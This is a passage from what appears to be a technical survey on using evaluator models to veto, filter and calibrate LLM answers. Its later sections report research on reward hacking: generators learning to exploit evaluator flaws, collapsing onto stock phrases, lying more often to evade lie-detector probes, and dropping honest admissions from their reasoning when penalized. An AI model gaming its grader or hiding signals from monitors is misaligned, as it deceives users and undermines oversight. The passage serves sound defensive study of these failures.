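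For evaluators that output a score, part of this decline may come from a badly placed cutoff. Iyengar compared 19 scoring models on answers from a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset each cutoff so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, and the overall difference disappeared. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. Resetting the cutoff corrects for this, but it isn't possible with a test that outputs only pass or fail.

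### Mistakes that judges share

Using several judges does little to reduce errors if they all make the same ones. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. A third of the answers fooled at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently.

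In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is the same judgment an evaluator makes when it checks a claim against a source. The correct labels were decided by a majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for repeated attempts, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

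The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel gave only as much information as 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

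A majority vote can even make accepted answers less accurate. Iyengar's Proposition 2 gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single judge accepts, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. The vote lowers the precision ceiling if and only if:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting hurts when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. A vote amplifies whatever most judges believe, so a wrong answer that is likely to fool any one judge is even more likely to fool the majority.

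One of Iyengar's examples shows this with a generator that is right 40% of the time. Every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and have a 75% chance of fooling any one judge, while the rest have a 5% chance. The table adds results for three judges:

| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
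|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 47% | 56% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 51% | 54% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| All three must accept | 90% | 25% | 70% |

For a veto, requiring every judge to accept an answer works better than requiring a majority, though errors the judges share still limit the benefit. If the judges' errors were independent, only 10% of wrong answers would get past all three. Requiring unanimity will usually also block more correct answers.

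Voting helped in some of Iyengar's cases but not in others. On MATH-500, going from one judge to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. That lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, though the average ceiling hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one judge, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. The judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, so a builder who used one average error rate for all questions would have expected about twice the real gain on GPQA.

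### Models judging their own text

A generator and an evaluator share the most mistakes when they are the same model. Stechly and colleagues reported GPT-4's failure on the graph-coloring puzzle in 2024, which was early evidence against self-checking. Later reasoning models also gained little from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. With answers from other model families, false acceptances fell slightly as the evaluator improved. Across pairs of different models, evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

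Models also favor their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling them which model wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly. The models were ranking overall quality rather than truth, so the study doesn't measure how many false statements each would accept.

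Some of this apparent favoritism may arise because the judge can't answer the question itself, which leaves it little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half of the earlier findings of favoritism were no longer statistically significant under this comparison. Llama 3.1 8B showed no preference for its own wrong answers on reading questions, while Gemma 2 9B still favored its own inferior responses by 23 percentage points on general requests.

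The wrong answer gets through in either case, but the remedies differ. If a judge favors its own style, paraphrasing the answer before judging it might help. If it lacks the knowledge, it needs better evidence, which a second model with the same gap won't provide.

### What makes a second check independent

A weak second evaluator with independent errors can block more wrong answers than a stronger one that tends to repeat the first evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the first evaluator accepts 20% of wrong answers, and the system releases an answer only if both evaluators accept it. If the second evaluator also accepts 20% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, 4% get through. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about the level in Kohli's panel, 10% get through. With a second evaluator that accepts 40% of wrong answers but errs independently, only 8% get through.

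Using a model from another developer does not guarantee this independence. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Another developer's model is still a reasonable default, because Lu's group found that judging worked better across model families than within them. Training the evaluator on labeled errors that the other models had not seen might help more, but Kohli leaves open whether specialized training can lower the correlation enough.

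An evaluator's mistakes are more likely to be independent of the language model's if the evaluator uses different evidence. An evaluator that looks up a birthday in an official register will make mistakes when the register is wrong or when it looks up the wrong person, and neither depends much on which dates a language model is likely to generate. But two evaluators that read the same incorrect web page are not independent, even if they come from different developers.

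A deterministic check, such as a calculation or a proof checker, also tends to fail for different reasons than a language model does. Xin's answer checkers failed on punctuation and large numbers, which have nothing to do with how convincing an answer sounds. But a check written by a language model can lose this advantage. The programs in VerifierBench were ordinary code, but they contained mistaken assumptions from the models that wrote them.

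A builder can measure whether two evaluators make independent mistakes by having them judge the same labeled wrong answers. If each accepts 20% and their mistakes are independent, both should accept the same answer about 4% of the time. If they both accept the same 12% of answers, adding the second evaluator helps much less than its own error rate suggests. The builder should compare them within each level of difficulty, because hard questions can make even unrelated evaluators fail together.

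### What to report

Two evaluations of the same evaluator can disagree because of details that researchers often leave out. Xin found that two configurations of one checking library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of equivalent answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore propose a reporting protocol. It is meant for experiments that train a generator on verdicts, but most of it applies to any veto:

- **The evaluator:** its name, version and settings, and the share of answers on which it gives a verdict at all.
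- **Its errors:** both error rates, or a summary of them with an interval, measured on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. A builder who doesn't train the generator can repeat the measurement after each change of model instead.
- **Attacks:** how a model-based evaluator responds to empty answers, stock phrases and other attempts to fool it.
- **Breakdowns:** results for each problem and category, and for more than one family of models.
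- **Raw data:** the individual verdicts and the code.

The individual verdicts are especially useful for building a veto. If two research groups publish their evaluators' verdicts on the same answers, a builder can calculate how much the evaluators' mistakes overlap without running either evaluator.

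## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows a block

After measuring an evaluator's errors, a builder must still set the minimum probability of correctness for releasing an answer and decide what the system should do with the answers it blocks. This minimum depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

### When to release an answer

Suppose a correct answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth nothing. If an answer has a chance q of being correct, releasing it is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. This is zero or more when:

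q ≥ c / (b + c)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should release any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. If an error does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and at 19 times it is 95%.

Blocking an answer can also have value if a person then answers the question. If that slower answer is worth s, a correct immediate answer is worth b, and an error does harm c, the threshold rises to (c + s)/(b + c). For example, if an error does four times as much harm as a correct immediate answer does good, and a person's answer is worth half as much as a correct immediate one, the threshold is 90%.

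When an evaluator only accepts or rejects answers, the rule applies to each group as a whole. In the earlier table of 100 answers, 63 of the 69 accepted answers were correct, so releasing them is worthwhile as long as an error does no more than 10.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Only 7 of the 31 blocked answers were correct, so blocking them is right even if an error does fairly little harm.

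### Checking the scores

If an evaluator outputs a score, the builder can use it as q only if the score is calibrated, meaning that of all the answers scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. To check this, the builder labels a sample of answers, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share that are correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share correct |
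|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.40 | 30% |

This evaluator is overconfident. Its scores differ from the share of correct answers by an average of 11 percentage points, weighted by the number of answers. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

If an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a builder who trusts the scores will release everything above 0.8. Those 600 answers are 83% correct overall, but the ones between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, so releasing them does more harm than good. With one point for each correct answer and minus four for each error, the answers above 0.9 total 200 points, while all 600 total only 100. The 80% rule applies to each answer, so the system should block a group that falls below 80% even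 when the overall average is higher.

The simplest repair is to replace each score with the share of correct answers in its group, so that 0.85 becomes 0.70, and then test the new scores on fresh labels. As with error rates, the builder should check each topic separately, because an evaluator can look calibrated overall and still be overconfident about obscure birthdays. Calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful. If 70% of answers are correct, an evaluator that scores every answer 0.7 is calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

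A builder with enough labels can also choose a cutoff directly, even if the scores aren't probabilities. An early example is GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions with a quotation from a web page as evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a second model on about 33,000 human comparisons of such answers. GopherCite generated up to 64 answers and picked the one the second model scored highest. If that score fell below a cutoff, GopherCite replied "I don't know".

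Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On short factual questions, 80% of answers passed when GopherCite answered everything, and just over 90% passed when it answered 70% of the questions. On questions asking for an explanation, the figures were 67% and 80%. About 57% of the short answers it withheld would therefore have passed, and about 37% of the explanations. If the harm from a bad answer equals the benefit of a good one, the cutoff was too strict for the short questions and about right for the explanations. If the harm is four times the benefit, withholding was worthwhile for both.

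On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, raters often found GopherCite's answers well supported by its quotations, but few of the answers were truthful. Menick and colleagues explain that a quotation can come from a document about a fictional world, so it can support a false answer.

### Four responses to a block

After a block, the system can abstain, try again, revise the answer using the evaluator's reasons, or delete the claim at fault.

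| Response | Accuracy of what goes out | Answer rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Set by the evaluator's first verdict | Lowest | One answer and one check |
| Try again | Usually falls over a mix of questions, as retries reach the hard ones | Rises | Another answer and check each time |
| Revise | Rises if the generator can fix the error, falls if it only learns what passes | Rises | As for trying again, plus writing and reading the reasons |
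| Delete the claim | Rises if the evaluator finds the false claims | Stays high for long answers | Splitting the answer and scoring each claim |

Deleting false claims can preserve most of a biography, but for a short question it is the same as abstaining, because removing the wrong birthday from "Kalai was born on 3 July" leaves no answer.

Retries and revisions often recover less than builders hope. InfoQ's November 2026 benchmark, *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, compared six kinds of added check on a system that extracts records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks beat paid models. The article recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy, because the first extraction limits what the system can deliver. If a generator gets 80 of 100 records right and the checks only withhold records, the system can deliver at most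 80 correct ones, however accurate the released records are.

Revision carries a further risk that it can keep a false claim and change only the wording, which retrying mostly avoids by drawing a new answer. Suppose an evaluator would accept 20% of the possible wordings of a false claim. If the generator keeps rewording the claim independently, the chance that at least one version is accepted rises to 67% after five versions and 89% after ten. The evaluator's reasons can help the generator find an acceptable wording faster. If it is told that "15 June" lacks a source, it may add "according to several biographies" and leave the date unchanged.

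Repeated revision is safe with critics like those in LLM-Modulo, for the rules they check, because they never accept a violation of their own rule. With a fallible evaluator, a builder can reduce the risk by limiting the number of revisions, requiring new evidence and not just new wording, and giving the final version to a second evaluator whose objections the generator has never seen. The builder should also measure the false acceptance rate separately for first drafts and revised ones, since the rate for first drafts will probably underestimate the rate for revised ones.

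### Cross-examining the answer

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses objections mainly to decide whether to trust an answer, not to improve it. In its method, prover-verifier deliberation, the generator answers a multiple-choice question and defends its choice with three to five separate claims and a short argument. The evaluator accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the generator can defend the claim or change its answer. If the evaluator has not accepted an answer by its turn limit, usually 12, the attempt counts as a rejection.

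The two models keep separate conversation histories, and the evaluator receives the generator's claims and argument but not its private reasoning. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the evaluator accepts it and the generator never changed it under questioning, because a change suggests that the generator's confidence was low.

The main test used 198 questions from GPQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the evaluator. For comparison, Sonnet also answered each question eight times without an evaluator. The table shows the published percentages as results per 100 questions and scores them. A correct answer adds one point, and an error subtracts either one point or four.

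| What the system releases | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common of eight answers, always | 83 | 17 | 0 | 67 | 17 |
| Answers the evaluator accepts | 65 | 12 | 23 | 53 | 16 |
| Answers it accepts after at least one challenge | 59 | 7 | 35 | 52 | 32 |
| Answers on which all eight attempts agree | 66 | 6 | 28 | 60 | 41 |
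| Answers that pass both of the last two tests | 52 | 2 | 46 | 50 | 44 |

If an error does no more harm than a correct answer does good, the best policy is to answer everything. If it does four times as much harm, the strictest policy is best. Deliberation alone did worse than agreement in both cases, though it needed about three to six model calls per question instead of eight. It was useful mainly because it caught errors that agreement missed. On 12 questions, all eight attempts agreed on a wrong answer, and the evaluator withheld its approval on eight of those questions.

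Separating the two roles helped. When Sonnet played both in a single reply, the system released 104 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. With Haiku as a separate evaluator that had to challenge at least once, it released 116 correct answers and 13 wrong ones.

We can sometimes learn more about a veto from the answers it blocks than from those it accepts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator and the small Gemini Flash-Lite as the evaluator, 97.3% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 94.4% of all the generator's answers. The published rates imply that the evaluator withheld about 78 correct answers to stop 8 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

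Using a stronger evaluator, GPT-5.5-pro, and allowing up to six attempts per question raised the share of answers accepted from 57% to 75%, and 97.3% of the accepted answers were again correct. This took about 29 calls per question instead of four. Because the evaluator and the number of attempts changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the retries helped.

Those retries closely resemble the search for wording described above. Before each new attempt, the generator receives a summary of earlier failures, while the evaluator starts afresh. Sedoc and colleagues discuss a version that would restart until the evaluator accepts an answer, and warn that its verdicts would be too optimistic because the accepted answer is the best of several attempts.

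Acceptance is also a less reliable sign that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, only 15% of accepted answers from the pair of Sonnet and Haiku were correct, compared with 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. With a much stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. That difference is useful, but 59% is far below an 80% threshold, so under the release rule the system would stay silent even after an acceptance.

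### Deleting claims with a guarantee

For longer answers, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes how to choose the cutoff for deletion so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set limits on future ones.

The builder first collects a calibration set, which is a sample of questions with the generator's answers. A model splits each answer into claims and scores them, and people label each claim true or false. The builder then finds the lowest safe cutoff for each answer, at or above which no false claim remains. Suppose an answer has four claims:

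- a true one scored 0.9
- a false one scored 0.7
- a true one scored 0.6
- a false one scored 0.3

The safe cutoff is just above 0.7, which leaves only the first claim. The true claim scored 0.6 is lost.

The builder sorts the safe cutoffs of the n answers in the calibration set from lowest to highest. The system uses the one at position (n + 1) × target, rounded up. For 50 answers and a target of 80%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the system uses the 41st cutoff. From then on, it deletes every claim that scores below that cutoff.

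If a new question comes from the same source as the 50 in the calibration set, its safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the lowest 41 places, in which case the system deletes every false claim, is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%. A target of 95% needs at least 19 labeled answers, and 99% needs at least 99.

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even one that assigns random numbers, because a poor method produces a higher cutoff and more deletions. The best realistic method Mohri and Hashimoto tried had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many contained each claim. About a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. In one biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted the date and place of birth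 but kept an account of his career. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

The 80% is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets, so it isn't guaranteed for questions about obscure people, or for a cutoff set from the particular 50 answers a builder labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their small data sets in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

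### When the guarantee fails or leaves nothing

The proof assumes that new questions and answers resemble the calibration set, and changing the generator can be enough to violate that assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set cutoffs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to the output of smaller models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

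The guarantee can fail even when the questions are identical. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that this happens when a model first sees others unanimously give a wrong answer, which shifts its scores. A threshold calibrated on isolated questions could fail in the same way in a conversation where a user insists on a falsehood.

The other weakness is that an empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on systems that search for evidence in several steps, where each search can depend on the last. They filtered claims by how closely the claim and the question matched a retrieved document. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of 60 questions, real search queries from Natural Questions and trivia from TriviaQA:

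| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Share of those answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, the system met its 95% target, with 96.4% of answers counted as fully supported, but nine in ten answers were empty. Only 72% of the rest were fully supported, hardly more than with the looser target. If the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a correct answer, the system would have scored better by never answering. On TriviaQA, the stricter target did remove errors, but it also removed half the answers. The score is one likely reason for the poor result, since a sentence with the wrong date can match a document about as closely as a sentence with the right one.

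A builder should therefore report how many answers remain after blocking and how accurate they are. Chen and colleagues add a third measure, whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to test entailment scored claims at least as well as much larger language models, using a small fraction of the computing.

Other methods are designed to preserve more of the answer when a claim fails. Deleting a step from a proof can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. For example, a system unsure of Kalai's birth date might say only that he was born in autumn. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, this method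 gave a controllable trade-off between accuracy and detail, and a generator could learn to do it by itself. It needs a limit on how vague claims can become, because otherwise it will reduce them to trivial truths.

If changing the cutoff also changes which answers the system draws, calibration takes much more computation because each cutoff needs a new set of answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this by calibrating on answers drawn before the cutoff applies.

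### What false rejections cost

The release rule counts each correct answer withheld, but the total doesn't show which users are affected. When GPT-5.4 answered the GPQA questions with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as evaluator, the system accepted 70% of the physics answers but only 16% of the chemistry answers. All 15 accepted chemistry answers were correct, but so were about 42 of the 78 withheld. A chemist would get little use from this system, even though 97.6% of the answers it accepted across all subjects were correct.

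A system with a veto tends to withhold answers to hard questions because evaluators reject far more correct answers to them, as Gupta and Joshi reported in their survey. It also tends to withhold answers to unusual questions, since a correct but rare answer may have few sources and may not appear in repeated samples. People often need the most help with these questions, because they can easily look up simple facts, such as the capital of France, for themselves.

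False rejections also push operators to lower the threshold, because users complain when a system refuses to answer but often don't notice a false answer. An operator who judges by complaints will therefore tend to set it too low. In the calibration example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.6 doubles the number of answers from 400 to 800, while the share correct falls from 90% to 83% and then to 75%. If each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts four, the score falls from 200 to 100 and then to minus 200.

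An operator can resist this by agreeing on b and c before launch and regularly labeling a random sample of released and blocked answers. Suppose an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If more than 80% of the blocked answers just below the cutoff are correct, the operator has a good reason to lower the cutoff. If only half are correct, the cutoff should stay where it is, and the complaints are a reason to improve the evaluator's evidence or pass those questions to a person.

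## Training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts

A veto doesn't improve the generator. If the evaluator blocks 31 of every 100 answers, it will keep blocking about 31 until the generator changes. A builder can lower that number by training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts, so that users get an answer more often. Gupta and Joshi note that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training, usually with an answer key or a set of software tests as the evaluator.

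The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the evaluator scores each one 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the generator's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all the answers pass or all fail, the generator learns nothing from that question.

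Training the generator on the evaluator's verdicts weakens the separation between the two, even if they have different weights and different evidence. Before training, the evaluator's mistakes do not affect what the generator writes. Afterwards, the generator favors whatever the evaluator accepted, including false statements. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 3 July as Kalai's birthday, training reinforces that date just as it would the real one.

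Researchers knew about this problem before anyone trained reasoning models this way. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward as the true one and trained language models against a learned approximation of it. The approximate score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. According to Gupta and Joshi, the difference now is that developers often treat the newer evaluators as exact.

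### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

Suppose the generator writes ten answers to a question, five right and five wrong, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On average, right answers score 0.9, wrong ones score 0.2, and the whole group scores 0.55. A right answer is therefore 0.35 above the average and a wrong one 0.35 below it. With a perfect evaluator, both gaps would be 0.5. The evaluator's mistakes have shrunk the signal to 70% of its full size, which is one minus both error rates:

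J = 1 − (1 − t) − f = t − f

An analysis by Rad and colleagues, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, predicts that the generator learns at a speed proportional to J, so that it learns nothing when J is zero and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks matched this prediction, except that false acceptances harmed learning somewhat more than false rejections did. With J at 0.3, the generator reached 16.0% when the evaluator's errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6% when they were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8% when the evaluator made no errors.

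Some generators can learn from very poor verdicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which leaves an average J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%. In other experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the training setup.

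The formula assumes that each mistake is random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. Real evaluators tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain property, and a generator can learn to write answers that have it.

### Mistakes the generator can learn to use

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They always knew the true answer, so they could plant one kind of mistake at a time in the evaluator and watch what happened. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems after training:

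| Evaluator's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a feature that goes with sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
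| Accepts anything with a feature that goes with faulty working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%, so the mistake in the last row left both models far worse than when they started. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. But random false rejections lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points within the 500 training steps.

False rejections did less harm when they followed a pattern, because the generator could avoid the pattern and still answer correctly. In an extreme case, the evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if an evaluator rejects every answer on some subject, the generator can't avoid the rejections and so can't learn that subject.

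The evaluator became less accurate during training when its errors were false acceptances. When it accepted answers within 10% of the right one, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so the groups no longer contained differing verdicts for the generator to learn from.

A lower error rate at the start did not guarantee a better model. Egashira's group halved the range of wrong answers that the evaluator accepted, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. This evaluator made strictly fewer mistakes, so a static audit would have ranked it higher, but training on it produced worse models, probably because it pushed every estimate in the same direction.

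In tests of 51 planted features, the outcome appeared to depend on how often the feature occurred before training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than average. Common features associated with wrong answers caused collapse. Features associated with right answers caused a plateau, and rare features associated with wrong answers gradually disappeared. The evaluator's mistake also had to be consistent, since the generators did not learn to use the most damaging feature when it caused the evaluator to err only half the time.

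A factual example shows why even a plateau is bad for a veto. Suppose half of a generator's answers name a source. Of those, 60% are right, while only 30% of the others are. The evaluator accepts every right answer, but also any wrong answer that names a source. Training then teaches the generator to name a source every time, and suppose that 60% of all its answers are now right:

| Per 100 answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
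|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 55 | 20 | 31% |
| After training | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% |

The veto has stopped working, and users see a larger share of false answers than before. A builder might mistake this for success, because the generator has improved and the system never blocks anything.

Generators have also learned to exploit evaluator weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a generator trained against a language model judge, where 94% of the outputs became a single stock phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. When researchers trained a generator on a model that scores each reasoning step, 43% of the gain in score vanished once they rephrased the answers. Truth doesn't depend on phrasing, so a builder can check any trained generator by rephrasing its answers and scoring them again.

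Beyond exploiting one weakness, a generator might also learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce it. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test for this and found signs of it in OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on the model or on how much it was trained.

### Mistakes that both components share

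For factual questions, errors that the generator and evaluator share may matter more than weaknesses the generator discovers. If the generator already answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the evaluator makes the same mistake, the wrong answer passes from the start. Zhu and Kang imitated this by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key for part of its training. Gupta and Joshi report that the model lost 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong in this way, and 9.8 points when all of it was. A mathematical correction that works for random errors failed here, even with the true error rate.

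The problem is worse when the evaluator judges by agreement among the generator's own answers, because training can make those answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. He et al. found that every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse when they trained on large collections of questions, though it could help on small ones.

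Outside evidence largely fixed this problem. In one experiment, the system used Lean to check the majority answer before rewarding it. Three models trained this way did almost as well on average as with a complete answer key, for example 35.40 against 35.56. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

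### Lie detectors and hallucination probes

Signals inside the generator are attractive as rewards because they take little compute to obtain. But training on them could teach the generator to hide the signals instead of becoming more truthful. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that either can happen.

The generators, with up to eight billion parameters, answered questions about facts in their instructions, so a lie was an answer that contradicted those facts. Simulated labelers preferred a lie to a true answer unless a probe on the model's activations flagged the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

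When a generator learned from its own attempts and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the generator's final answers were lies. When the detector caught 95%, about 8% of final answers were lies. Generators that learned from a fixed set of answers, with less room to explore, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Keeping the generator close to an honest starting model also reduced lying.

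The scoring shows that the dishonest generators had learned which lies would pass. If the detector catches 57% of lies, lies chosen at random earn an average of 0.29 points, much less than the truth. Yet a generator trained with that detector lied 93% of the time. Most of its answers got detector scores below the cutoff but above those of true answers, so a stricter cutoff would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

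These conditions are harsher than those in most truth systems, because the labelers rewarded lies more than true answers. An ordinary evaluator gives a right answer and an undetected wrong one the same reward. But a lie detector looks for statements that the model represents as false, and a model that guesses a birthday may not represent its guess as false. Cundy and Gleave also used only one dataset, so the 70% figure is unlikely to hold exactly in other systems.

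In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward truthfulness in long factual answers from the model Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably made up, and the generator then kept, withdrew or corrected each one. A different set scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the generator trained on those scores. Throughout training, the scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the generator couldn't raise its scores by changing its own activations.

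The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of that reduction came from training. The trained generator made 10% fewer without any checking. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the generator wrote it, which also made later claims more accurate. Using the same detector and inserting corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 31%.

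Prasad's group looked for signs of evasion and found none. The trained generator made about as many checkable claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it had not improved by saying less. The scoring probes identified good corrections equally well whether applied to the trained model or the original. Training for 300 steps with the probes as scorers cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if a large model with web search had done the scoring.

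However, the same large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the probes' labels and graded the results. If the generator had learned to write falsehoods that Gemini accepts, the main results would not show it, although the researchers also audited examples by hand. The detector also caught only 56% of the trained generator's false claims, so a veto based on it would release the other 44%.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

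Some evaluators read the reasoning that a generator writes before its answer, which can be excellent evidence. If the reasoning includes "I don't know this date, so I'll guess", the evaluator has enough to reject the answer. But if training penalizes such admissions, the easiest way for the generator to improve its score is to stop writing them.

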